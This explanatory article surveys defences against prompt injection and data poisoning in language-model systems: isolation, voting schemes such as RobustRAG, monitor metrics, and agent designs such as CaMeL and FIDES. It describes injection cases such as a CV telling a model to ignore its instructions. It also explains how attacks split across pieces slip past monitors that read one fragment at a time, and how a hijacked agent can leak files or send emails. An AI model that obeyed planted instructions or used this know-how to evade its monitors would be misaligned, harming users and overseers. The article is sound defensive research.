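# Splitting AI inputs for safety and the harm that single pieces do not show

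## What does it mean to check an input in pieces?

Checking an input in pieces means splitting a document, a conversation or a record of work into smaller parts and judging each part on its own. Designers of AI systems do this partly for protection, because if one part contains hostile text, the damage stays close to where it started. Auditors and bank supervisors have long experience of reviewing things one at a time, and they know that this can miss harm that exists only in the combination of parts that each look fine.

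The systems discussed here run on large language models, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as AI models trained on large amounts of text to perform tasks such as generating, translating or summarising it. A user submits a prompt, and the model produces a continuation. Because a model's training doesn't cover a company's internal files or this morning's news, developers often use software to fetch relevant documents and paste them into the prompt. This is called retrieval-augmented generation.

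An agent is a language model run in a loop. At each step, the model reads the conversation so far and either writes text or calls a tool, such as a web search or an email program, and the software adds the tool's output to the conversation before the next step (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than a hundred contributors, also describes agents as making plans, delegating to other agents and working with little or no human oversight. After an hour, the conversation contains text by many authors, most of them unknown to the user.

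Some of those authors may be hostile. Prompt injection is the placing of text in material a model reads so that the model follows someone else's instructions. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score job applications. One applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate. This can work because a language model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, with no internal boundary between instructions and data. David C doubts that anyone will ever completely fix this weakness. The harm can be greater with an agent, because a hijacked agent can leak confidential files, run commands or send emails on the attacker's behalf (*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against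 Indirect Prompt Injection*, 2026).

The usual safeguard is a monitor, which is a model, program or person that checks inputs or behaviour and can raise an alarm. Pramod and colleagues break a monitor down into what it can read (its observation view), how often it gives a verdict, and the function that turns what it reads into a suspicion score. The monitor flags a case when the score reaches a set threshold. The observation view covers the form of the input as well as the amount. A monitor may receive an entire file and still get no information from it if the file is in an encoding the monitor cannot read.

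### Cutting and isolating

Checking an input in pieces usually combines two distinct operations, cutting and context isolation. Cutting divides a larger input, task or record into pieces called fragments. Context isolation means processing the fragments separately, so that text in one cannot influence how another is handled.

Splitting an input does not necessarily isolate the pieces from each other. For example, a program might read a long contract page by page and carry its notes from one page to the next. An instruction planted on page 3 can get into the notes and then affect how the program reads page 40.

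An input can be divided in several ways. The simplest is by length, as when software splits a long text into pieces of a few hundred words. It can also be divided by time, with each message, step or day as a piece. In a system of several agents, where one plans, others fetch or write, and a last one assembles the result, each agent's output is a natural piece. A session (one conversation from start to finish) can be a piece of a longer project, and the activity on one account can be a piece of what a group of people is doing. A monitor that reads every word of a session therefore still reads only a piece of the work if that work runs over several sessions or accounts.

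### A forged memo and a sham supplier

Suppose an employee asks a company's assistant how long customers have to return a product, and the software fetches fifty documents. One is a forged memo with an instruction to ignore everything else and answer "ninety days". If the software pastes all fifty into a single prompt, the forged instruction appears alongside the genuine documents, and the model may follow it, letting one document determine the whole answer.

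With context isolation, the software asks the question fifty times, with one document in each prompt, and counts the answers. The model may still obey the forged memo in the one prompt that contains it. But the result might be one vote for ninety days, twenty votes for thirty days from the genuine documents that mention the return period, and twenty-nine blanks, so the memo is outvoted. The memo is a concentrated attack, meaning one whose harmful content sits in one fragment or a few. However, if only one genuine document mentioned the return period, the vote would be a tie, and if the answer required combining a date in one document with a rule in another, no single prompt would contain enough to work it out.

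A company's finance department might review only payments above $10,000. Over several months, the company could pay fifteen $4,000 invoices from a sham supplier that has delivered nothing. Every payment would pass without review because each is below the limit, even though together they total $60,000.

A lower limit would not help much, because a reviewer who saw each invoice alone could find all fifteen bills and their amounts plausible. Voting helped with the documents, but it would not help here, since fifteen reviewers with one invoice each would all approve. The payments are an example of distributed harm, which appears only when several fragments that each look acceptable alone are combined.

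Auditors know this pattern. The Palm Beach County Office of Inspector General's *Splitting Purchases* (2025) defines a split purchase as the intentional division of a purchase into smaller ones to stay within limits, and warns that it can cover up payments to fictitious vendors. Nearly all of the warning signs it lists are relations between purchases, such as similar orders from the same supplier just under a limit, sequential invoices, or the same goods bought by several cardholders in one department. The NHS Counter Fraud Authority's *Contract Splitting*, a guide for the British health service, tells finance teams to look for many smaller payments to a single supplier with no contract. A reviewer who sees only one invoice can't check for any of these signs.

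Splitting doesn't always hide harm, though. If one of the fifteen invoices listed an employee's own bank account for payment, checking that invoice alone could expose the scheme. Hu and Wang (2026) make the same point about groups of AI agents in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*. The pieces of a divided attack can still contain suspicious words or visible links to their source, and a monitor that reads one piece at a time may catch those. The attack is harder to catch when every fragment looks harmless to the monitor but the combined object is harmful, a condition they call local benignness.

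### Counting catches and false alarms

Measuring how well a monitor works takes at least two numbers. The true positive rate is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Suppose a monitor checks 20 harmful cases and 1,000 harmless ones. It flags 15 of the harmful cases, for a true positive rate of 75%, and 50 of the harmless ones, for a false positive rate of 5%. The person who reviews the alarms then has 65 cases to read, 50 of which are harmless. Harm is usually rarer than this in real traffic, so an even larger share of the alarms would be false.

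A monitor's catch rate and false positive rate each mean little alone. A monitor that flags everything, for example, catches all the harm. Researchers therefore commonly fix the false positive rate at a level the operator could accept, then compare how much harm each monitor catches. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) used this method to compare a language model that reads the text with a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. With both monitors set to flag at most 5% of benign records of agents' work, the classifier caught 93.1% of harmful chunks and the language model caught 72.7%.

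That result counts catches by chunk but false alarms by whole record. The choice of unit matters once records are split. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks, and a harmless record consists of twenty chunks, the chance of at least one false alarm in the record is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, assuming the errors are independent. The same monitor's false positive rate could therefore be accurately reported as 1% or about 18%, depending on whether each chunk or each record counts as a case.

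Both rates also change with the threshold. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance over all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. If two harmful cases score 9 and 5, and three harmless ones score 6, 4 and 2, there are six pairs. The 9 is higher than all three harmless scores and the 5 is higher than two of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

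In the sham supplier example, suppose the suspicion score is the size of a payment, and the company's honest payments are $2,000, $4,000 and $6,000. A sham payment of $4,000 is larger than one of these, equal to one and smaller than one, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. The score is useless here at any threshold. Now suppose the score is the total paid to each supplier, and three honest suppliers have received $8,000, $30,000 and $90,000. The sham supplier's total of $60,000 is higher than two of the three, which gives an AUROC of 0.67. Adding up the payments helps, but only partly, because honest suppliers can also have large totals. A reviewer would want to know about the missing contract as well.

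What a monitor judges can matter as much as how much it reads. Pramod and colleagues found that on prompt injection, monitors judging the agent's actions scored 0.99, while monitors judging the content of the conversation scored 0.52, barely better than chance.

### What the worker sees and what the overseer sees

"Splitting" can mean narrowing what the worker sees or narrowing what the overseer sees, and confusing the two causes a lot of trouble. In the memo case, the narrow view belongs to the worker, the model that produces the answer. In the payments case, it belongs to the overseer, the reviewer who is supposed to catch fraud. Developers isolate a worker on purpose, to protect it, while overseers often end up with narrow views because wide ones are expensive. Alfano and colleagues note that having a second language model check each step of an agent's work adds significant cost and delay,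 and joining records together means still more reading. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard monitors score one agent's context at a time, even though in reported misuse the harm rarely sits in one request.

The two views need not be equally narrow. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Reporting* (2003), a ruling by the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, deals with a customer who hands $7,000 in cash to each of two outlets of the same money transmitter on the same day. Neither outlet knows about the other transaction, but the licensed company above them knows about both. FinCEN ruled that the company must file the report that US law requires for cash above $10,000. The outlets did not need to know about each other's transactions, because the company could see both and was responsible for adding them up.

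Even then, somebody has to decide which pieces belong together. *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, requires financial institutions other than casinos to treat several cash transactions as one if they know that the transactions are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in or out during one business day. FinCEN's ruling mentions a separate, continuing duty to watch for suspicious activity, which has no such fixed rule for adding transactions together.

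In some AI products, the system that does the work reads more than the system that oversees it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses a classifier to approve or block the actions of its coding agent. The agent works with the full conversation, but the classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic strips out the agent's own messages and the output of its tools, and a separate probe screens that output for prompt injection. Dividing the input by type of material in this way prevents an instruction hidden in a web page that the agent fetched from reaching the classifier directly. However, the classifier must then judge an action without the page that may have prompted it.

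According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the agent returns to asking the user for approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. This counter is a very limited form of memory that tracks only actions the classifier has blocked. A stateful monitor keeps evidence from earlier fragments, including those that passed, and uses it to judge later ones.

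If a company isolated every worker but showed the overseer everything, the forged memo would be back among the other forty-nine documents, this time in the overseer's prompt. If the overseer is a language model, it has the same trouble telling instructions from data as the worker did. The company could show it less, perhaps only the fifty answers or the payment totals. That would keep out the memo's wording, but also any evidence that the answers and totals omit. Showing the overseer more also takes more computing time and brings in harmless patterns that resemble harmful ones. A finance department that adds up its payments by supplier will find the sham, but also the cleaning firm that has sent an honest bill for $4,000 every month for fifteen months.

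## How does answering from separate passages limit a hostile one?

In the forged memo example, the software put each of fifty documents in its own prompt and counted the answers, so the memo got only one vote. A published defence works nearly the same way, and its designers proved how many hostile documents it can withstand.

The defence protects retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software typically pastes about ten retrieved passages into the prompt. According to *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), the prompt also tells the model to answer from the passages and not from memory, so a bad passage can strongly influence the answer. The passage might contain a prompt injection or just a false claim, such as that Mount Fuji is the world's highest mountain.

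Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced the defence as RobustRAG in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* and called its strategy isolate-then-aggregate. In the first version, a workshop poster, the model answered from each passage alone. The full paper also lets it answer from small groups of passages.

### Isolate, then aggregate

The software divides the retrieved passages into groups of neighbours by rank. It runs the model once on each group, with the question and an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the group contains nothing relevant. No prompt contains text from more than one group. The software then combines the answers into one.

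The guarantee comes from the isolation. A hostile passage can put anything it likes into its own group's answer, but the answers from the other groups come out exactly as they would have without it. (The model always picks its most probable next word, so the same prompt always produces the same answer.)

Combining answers is harder when they are worded text than in the memo example, where every answer was a number of days. If one group produces "Mount Everest" and another "Everest is the highest", a simple count treats them as different answers. The software could use a model to reconcile all the answers, but that would put the hostile answer in the same prompt as the others. Xiang and colleagues therefore designed two methods that limit how much any one group can contribute.

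One method extracts keywords (informative words and phrases) from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. It drops keywords with low counts, sorts the rest alphabetically, and gives them to the model with the question but without any passages. Repeating a keyword within an answer doesn't raise its count, so one corrupted group can add at most one to any keyword's count.

Suppose there are ten groups of one passage each, and all ten produce an answer. With the settings used for short questions, a word must appear in at least two answers to be kept. "Everest" is kept because it appears in eight of the genuine answers, while "Fuji" is dropped because it appears only in the corrupted one. If one genuine answer also contains "Sagarmatha", the mountain's Nepali name, the attacker can decide whether that word is kept by including it in the corrupted answer or leaving it out. To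 certify the result, the researchers generate the final answer for every combination of such borderline words and take the worst. With more than fifteen borderline words, the combinations run into the tens of thousands, so the researchers count the question as uncertified.

Keywords lose a lot of information when the answer is a long text, so the other method combines the groups' results while the model writes. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after giving every possible token a probability. At each step, the software gets these probabilities separately for each group, adds them up, and appends the token with the highest total to one shared answer. The model then continues from that answer for every group.

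No probability can exceed 1, so a corrupted group can add at most 1 to any token's total. If nine clean groups give "Everest" a total of 7.4 and the second-highest token 0.9, one corrupted group can narrow the gap from 6.5 to no less than 5.5. When the gap is small, the software can fall back on the token the model would write with no passages, which no attacker can influence through retrieval. This works well for biographies and other long texts, since many words follow from the sentence so far, but it makes the text rely more on the model's memory.

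### When a vote is safe

The proof is simplest for multiple-choice questions, where the software can count votes. Suppose each passage is its own group and an attacker can add up to *k*′ passages to a list of *k*. Adding *k*′ passages pushes *k*′ benign ones off the bottom of the list, leaving *k* − *k*′. Let the leading answer among these remaining benign passages have *A* votes and the runner-up *B*.

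The attacker can't take votes away from the leader, because no hostile text reaches the benign prompts. At most, the attacker can give all *k*′ corrupted votes to the runner-up, for a total of *B* + *k*′. The leader is therefore certain to win if its lead, *A* − *B*, is greater than *k*′.

If one of ten passages is corrupted and the nine benign votes split six to three, the lead of three is greater than the one corrupted vote, so the certificate holds. The worst possible result is six to four. If three passages are corrupted and the seven benign votes split four to three, the attacker could turn that lead of one into a four-to-six loss, so there is no certificate. A six-to-one split would have been safe. An uncertified answer may still be right, but the proof does not guarantee it.

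An attacker who can overwrite genuine passages is more dangerous than one who can only add new ones. Overwriting a passage can take a vote from the leading answer and give one to the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by two. The lead among the original passages must then be greater than 2*k*′. In the tests by Xiang and colleagues, the share of multiple-choice questions with a certified correct answer fell from 71% to 59% when the attacker could overwrite one passage instead of adding one.

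To compute these certificates, the researchers need the correct answer and clean starting passages, which they have for a set of test questions. An operator who receives a live question has neither, so certified accuracy measures how the defence does on a benchmark, and the operator can't use it to tell which live answers are safe.

### Choosing the group size

The number of passages per group is adjustable. Larger groups let the model combine facts from several passages and are less likely to contain nothing useful. But they also leave fewer votes, and a single hostile passage spoils its whole group. The table shows the effect of group size for ten passages, one of them corrupted.

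| Passages per group | Groups | Clean groups | Largest possible lead | Can the vote be safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 9 | Yes |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | No |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |

With two groups, one clean and one corrupted, the vote is one to one at best, so there is no majority. With a single group, the defence is the same as ordinary retrieval-augmented generation. Several hostile passages do less damage if they are in the same group, but a certificate has to allow for the worst case, where each one corrupts a different group.

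Answering from a few passages at a time, rather than one, can preserve accuracy and keep some of the protection. When Xiang and colleagues combined probabilities from single passages, one model scored 7 percentage points lower on clean questions than it did with ordinary retrieval. Groups of three removed the loss and still left some questions certified, though fewer than with single passages.

### How well it worked

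The researchers tested RobustRAG on 100 questions about recent news from RealtimeQA, 100 questions that people had typed into a search engine from Natural Questions, and 50 requests for short biographies. For each, they took the top ten passages from Google Search and assumed that one was corrupted. They used Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, all far weaker than the models in use in 2026.

On RealtimeQA with open answers and no corrupted passages, Mistral got 71% of questions right with keyword counting, 69% with ordinary retrieval and 8% with no retrieval. Keyword counting had a certified accuracy of 38%, meaning that for 38% of questions the answer stays correct whatever an attacker writes in one added passage, even if the attacker knows every detail of the defence. Ordinary retrieval had no certified accuracy.

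The defence did much better against actual attacks than the certificates guarantee. This is expected, because a certificate covers every possible attack and Xiang and colleagues tried only two, prompt injection and passages of false evidence. The defence cut the share of questions on which the attacker got the chosen wrong answer from over 90% in the worst cases to about 10%. With Llama-2 on RealtimeQA, for example, prompt injection succeeded 97% of the time against ordinary retrieval and 12% against keyword counting, while accuracy under attack rose from 1% to 64%.

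Scores fell more on long answers. On biographies, which another model graded out of 100, Mistral scored 78.4 with ordinary retrieval, 71.2 with combined probabilities and 64.8 with keywords, all without an attack. RobustRAG also took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long per question. The increase is less than tenfold, despite the ten model calls, because each prompt contains only one passage and the system can run the calls in parallel.

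This defense depends on few passages being corrupted. If five of the ten are hostile, the other five can't outvote them, and certified accuracy drops to zero. The limit can be much lower, because only passages that help answer the question produce useful votes. If only two of the ten do, two hostile passages are enough to tie. Xiang and colleagues consider a small number of corrupted passages realistic for web search, where an attacker has to get each page past the search engine's ranking. But the certificate is based on the number of corrupted passages, not the number of attackers, so someone who publishes four of the ten results has four votes.

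### When no single passage has the answer

RobustRAG also needs the answer to be available within a single group of passages, which is not the case for many questions. *DeFT-RAG* (2026) describes a multi-hop question as one that needs a chain of facts from different passages, some of which can be found only after others are known. Ordinary retrieval already struggles with these questions, finding all the necessary passages for only 7% of the three-step questions in the MuSiQue test set.

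Kumar (2026), in *Verification Without Sufficiency*, gives the example of a question about the government position of the actress who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. One passage, about the film, identifies her as Shirley Temple but doesn't give the position. Another, about Temple, gives the position, but nothing in it matches the wording of the question, so a model that reads only this passage has nothing to connect it with the film. Ten isolated prompts could therefore all produce blanks even though the retrieved passages together contain the full answer.

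Kumar studied a common quality check rather than attacks. In this check, a small model scores each retrieved passage on whether it supports an answer and discards those that fail. On questions that one passage can answer, the check separated useful passages from distractors with an AUROC of 0.927. On three sets of multi-hop questions, the AUROC was only 0.643, 0.523 and 0.560. When Kumar gave the checker the correct answer and both necessary passages at once, the AUROC was 0.881, compared with 0.664 for single passages.

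The check also made the final answers worse. On HotpotQA, a set of two-step questions, a small model got 47.0% right with no filtering and 33.6% with it, because the filter removed passages the model needed. The loss grew with model size, from the smallest model, with half a billion parameters (adjustable numbers), to the largest, with three billion, which could have made better use of the missing evidence. If the same holds for isolation, the defence could reduce accuracy more in the much stronger models of 2026, though nobody in these studies has measured that.

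The results for RobustRAG are less clear. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested its keyword version on HotpotQA in *PRA-RAG*. Compared with ordinary retrieval, it raised accuracy without an attack from 55% to 57% with the model Mistral but lowered it from 55% to 44% with Vicuna. One possible reason accuracy did not fall with Mistral is that some questions designed to need two passages can be answered from one passage and the model's memory. Protection was also weaker on HotpotQA, at least with Mistral, where an attack succeeded on 24% of questions, compared with 9% for the same attack on Natural Questions.

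Xiang and colleagues left multi-hop questions to future work, but suggested breaking each one into simple questions and holding a separate vote on each. The software would first ask who played Corliss Archer, then which government position Shirley Temple held. Kumar's results offer some support for this. When the checker judged passages against the right sub-question instead of the original question, its AUROC for later steps rose from 0.546 to 0.840. However, those sub-questions came with the test set, and when a language model had to write them, the score reached only 0.637 and the gain disappeared on questions with more than two steps. A chain of votes is also safe only if every vote is, because an attacker who wins the first one can make the software ask its next question about the wrong actress.

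### Voting on what to read

More recent defences try to avoid answering from fragments alone. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with RobustRAG, uses the isolated answers only to choose documents. A model trained to detect contradictions compares every pair of answers. The software then finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, breaking ties in favour of higher-ranked documents, and gives that set to the language model in a single prompt.

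This greatly improved long answers. In a test with GPT-4o-mini on biographies, RobustRAG scored 61.2 out of 100 without an attack, ordinary retrieval 81 and the new method 80.1. When the lowest-ranked of ten documents contained a prompt injection, ordinary retrieval fell to 9.8, while RobustRAG scored 61.4 and the new method 79. The selection was also fairly quick, raising the typical time per question from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds with Mistral and ten documents.

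The guarantee is weaker than RobustRAG's in that it depends on how well the contradiction detector works, whereas RobustRAG's holds whatever the corrupted passage contains. With a perfect detector, the method keeps exactly the benign documents as long as fewer than half are corrupted. With an imperfect one, the proof allows at most a fifth of the documents to be corrupted, requires the detector's error rates to stay below set limits, and gives a high probability instead of a certainty. It also requires a document to behave the same way alone as beside others. This requirement matters because the chosen documents share a prompt, so any hostile one that gets through can influence how the model reads the rest.

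Shen and colleagues also report that a version for fifty documents held up reasonably well with 40% of them corrupted, while RobustRAG's accuracy fell much faster. But the method samples documents at random with a strong preference for high ranks, and the test corrupted the lowest-ranked ones. With the weights the researchers chose, the bottom twenty documents together get less than 4% of the draws. The result shows how useful a trustworthy ranking is, but it is little evidence of how the method would perform against an attacker who can get documents ranked at the top.

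Even this method doesn't solve the multi-hop problem, because the software removes any document that leads to the answer "I don't know" before it looks for contradictions. The passage about Shirley Temple could easily be one of those, and then it would never reach the shared prompt.

Tan and colleagues instead let the fragments overlap. Their software forms all 56 possible sets of three passages from the eight retrieved and maps each set to a point, placing sets with similar meanings close together. It looks for the tightest cluster that contains more than half of the points, and builds the model's input from the set at its centre. Related passages now appear together in some sets, but a hostile passage also appears alongside many clean ones. A single bad passage appears in 21 of the 56 sets, which leaves a majority of 35 clean ones. Two bad passages leave only 20 clean sets, which is no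 longer a majority, whereas giving each of the eight passages its own vote would still leave six clean votes.

The method was faster than RobustRAG in the same test, taking about 6 seconds per question against 26 or 27. Its certificate limits how far the attacker can shift the meaning of the combined input, but does not prove that the answer stays correct. On HotpotQA under attack, the method cut the attacker's success rate with Mistral to 3%, but its accuracy was only 37%, compared with 56% for RobustRAG. With Vicuna, it was more accurate than RobustRAG, at 49% against 31%.

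Voting treats agreement between passages as a good sign, but an attacker may plant several passages that make the same false claim. *GuardRAG* (2026) therefore groups similar passages and removes suspicious groups, with no extra calls to the language model. According to the paper, a small number of hostile passages may not form a visible pattern, and honest sources that agree closely can look like a coordinated attack. The method is therefore weakest against a single hostile passage, which is the case RobustRAG handles best.

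### The same vote over training data

An attacker may also tamper with the examples from which a model learns, and isolation then means training separate models. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, build on shard-and-aggregate, an earlier defence for classifiers. They divide the training data into shards that don't overlap and train one model on each, so a corrupted example can affect only one model. The models then vote on every token of the output.

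The proof assumes the worst case, in which one altered example gives the attacker full control of that model's vote. The attacker can then move the vote from the leader to the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by two, just as overwriting a retrieved passage does. An output is safe against *k* altered examples if it leads by at least 2*k* + 1 votes.

In the largest experiment, Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 examples of agents using software tools into 500 shards of 100 and fine-tuned a small language model on each. In the median test case, an attacker would have to alter at least 249 examples, or about 0.5% of the data, to make the system call a different tool. That is close to the maximum for 500 voting models, since switching 250 votes could tie even a unanimous vote. The ensemble chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the same model without fine-tuning.

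The system is slow to run. One model took 0.3 seconds to respond, while running all 500 one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds. Running them in parallel would cut the time but require far more hardware. Training just the last three layers of each model made the system about six times faster, but lowered its accuracy to 54% and the median number of altered examples it could resist to 163.

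Longer outputs bring back the problem of free text. If the models vote on each token, they must all wait for the result before continuing. Voting on whole phrases reduces the waiting, but it splits the vote between phrases that differ by even one word.

Ghitu and Wicker also tested a real poisoning attack, using only 20 shards and altering 10% of the data. For one model and target, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.73% of the time against the ensemble. The certificate can't explain this drop, because a vote among 20 models can guarantee safety against at most nine altered examples. With a tenth of the data altered, nearly every shard would have contained some. The vote helped well beyond what the proof guarantees, but an operator can't count on the same result against another attack.

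## How do agent designs keep untrusted text away from decisions?

Voting works when several passages answer the same question, but an agent often has to act on a single email, where a vote is little help. Agent designers therefore use a different form of context isolation. One part of the system reads untrusted text, another part chooses the actions, and software restricts what can pass between them.

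These designs restrict what untrusted text can cause an agent to do, so they do not depend on recognising hostile text. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue that detectors make attacks harder but can't be guaranteed to stop them all. They propose that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger an action with harmful side effects. This rule limits the kinds of task an agent can do.

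Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the three newest emails, send the summary to a colleague called Dana, and add a meeting to the calendar if any of the emails requests one. An attacker wrote one of the emails and included an instruction to forward the user's other mail to a stranger. An ordinary agent reads all three emails in the same conversation where it chooses its next action, so it may follow the attacker's instruction.

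### Planning before reading

In the plan-then-execute pattern, the agent lists its actions before it opens any email, and the software refuses any action not on the list. The hostile email can't add a forwarding step, but it can still change the summary Dana gets. The agent also has to decide whether to list the meeting booking before it has read the request. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect little loss for most email tasks if the format of the plan is flexible enough.

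The map-reduce pattern processes each email separately, as RobustRAG does with passages, but the model reading each email has no tools and can return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no to "Does this email ask for a meeting?" A yes or no can't contain an instruction, so ordinary code or another model can safely combine the answers. At worst, the user gets an unwanted meeting, which the attacker could also have arranged with a normal meeting request. However, yes-or-no answers don't contain enough information to write a summary.

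In 2023, the software developer Simon Willison proposed a more general version, the dual LLM pattern. A privileged model takes the user's request, makes the plan and can call tools, but never reads the emails. A quarantined model reads the emails but has no tools. When the privileged model requests a summary, ordinary software stores the quarantined model's text and returns only a label, such as $SUMMARY. The privileged model then issues a command to send $SUMMARY to Dana, and the software replaces the label with the text just before sending.

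The hostile email can now corrupt an answer but can't add a request. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis of such designs, makes this distinction. The corrupted answer can still do damage. The quarantined model has read all three emails, so the summary might include a confidential detail that Dana should not have. It might also contain a new injection aimed at Dana's assistant.

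### CaMeL: a program with labelled data

Debenedetti and colleagues built on Willison's pattern in 2025 with CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning). CaMeL separates control flow, meaning which actions happen and in what order, from data flow, meaning what information goes into each action. The privileged model writes a short program from the user's request alone. For the email task, it might look like this:

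```
emails  = read_emails(3)
summary = quarantined("Summarise these emails", emails)
send_message("Dana", summary)
meeting = quarantined("Find any meeting request", emails)
if meeting.requested:
    create_event(meeting.details)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. Because a program can contain an "if" statement, CaMeL can handle the meeting as well as the summary. The emails can affect whether the program's last line runs, but they can't add lines to it.

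The interpreter also protects the data flow. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), it labels every value with its source and who may read it, and a policy uses these labels to allow or deny each tool call. If only the user may read one of the emails, the policy can stop a summary of it from going to Dana. The policy does not check whether the summary is true.

CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent, but many products now use several, with an orchestrator that assigns work to specialised sub-agents. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that a group of agents can be insecure even if CaMeL protects each one. The orchestrator may put text from an untrusted source into its request to a sub-agent, which treats the whole request as a trusted instruction. The researchers' fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels and makes the interpreter keep them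 apart.

They used 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench to measure how much the design reduces task completion. In this test, an orchestrator and four sub-agents answer questions about industrial equipment. The table shows the share of tasks completed with no attack.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
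| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% |

The margins of error are between 5 and 10 percentage points, so most of the differences between the last two columns could be chance. CaMeL itself clearly reduces the number of tasks completed, though much less for GPT-5.5 than for the weakest model. Most failures happened because the agent had to commit to a program before it had any results, whereas an ordinary agent can add a step when it finds it needs one. The tests ran without data-flow policies, which could block more tasks.

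Peters-Gill and colleagues tested security on office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with planted injections. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. But even without CaMeL, no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 and only 1.5% succeeded against Fable 5. On this benchmark, CaMeL therefore made the two strongest models somewhat less useful for almost no measured gain in security. The case for using it with such models is that real attackers adapt, while the benchmark's attacks are fixed. A large public competition also found successful attacks against every leading model it covered.

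A guarantee also holds only if the software fully enforces it. CaMeL's interpreter can miss some indirect effects of untrusted data on a value. The benchmark *INFUSE* (2026) tested a CaMeL-style control adapted to agents that use the command line and found no measurable drop in successful attacks. *INFUSE* limits this result to its own adaptation.

### FIDES: labels that follow the data

CaMeL fixes the whole program at the start. FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025), instead lets the planning model choose one step at a time and uses labels to determine which steps are still safe.

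Each piece of data has an integrity label (trusted or untrusted) and a confidentiality label that lists who may read it. Anything made from several pieces, such as a summary, is untrusted if any of its sources is untrusted, and only people who may read every source may read it. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one email, and Ben, Carla and Dana may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. A strict policy would therefore stop the summary from being sent to Dana. A looser policy would allow it if the decision to send it came only from trusted text, on the assumption that the user meant to share it.

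When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner may open the variable, but its whole conversation then becomes untrusted, and the policy blocks consequential actions from that point on. FIDES can complete the email task as follows:

1. The planner calls the tool that reads the emails, and their text goes into a variable.
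2. A quarantined model summarises them into a second variable, which the planner sends to Dana unread.
3. The quarantined model answers yes or no to whether there is a meeting request, and the planner reads this one answer.
4. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into another variable, which the planner passes to the calendar.

The third step lets untrusted data influence the planner. Costa and colleagues consider this acceptable because a single yes-or-no answer is very unlikely to carry an injection, and a policy can make an exception for it. They left such restricted answers out of their experiments because few of the test tasks needed them.

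The hostile email can still make the summary empty or wrong. FIDES also doesn't prevent an observer from inferring information from the agent's behaviour. For example, a new calendar entry probably means someone asked for a meeting.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 everyday tasks for agents, with the 2024 model GPT-4o. Against an ordinary agent, 152 injections succeeded, while none succeeded against FIDES with its policies. But when there was no attack, the ordinary agent completed 98.8% of the banking tasks and FIDES completed only 52.5%. Many of those tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policy forbids.

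Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, object to this comparison because real products without such protection usually ask a person to approve each consequential action, so a fair test should count the approvals. They built an agent called Prudentia on top of FIDES and gave its planner information about the labels and policies, so that it could avoid opening variables unnecessarily. With the model o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without any approvals, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an ordinary agent that had to ask for approval. With o4-mini and unlimited approvals, Prudentia completed about as many tasks as FIDES (73.2% against 75.7%) with about half as many approvals (19.2 against 36.8 over the whole benchmark).

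*Twin Agent* (2026) describes a looser design that gives up the guarantee. One agent explores the untrusted material and sends short hints to a second agent, which acts. The limit on the hints sets the balance between security and usefulness, but stronger attacks might still get through.

### Hiding parts of a web page

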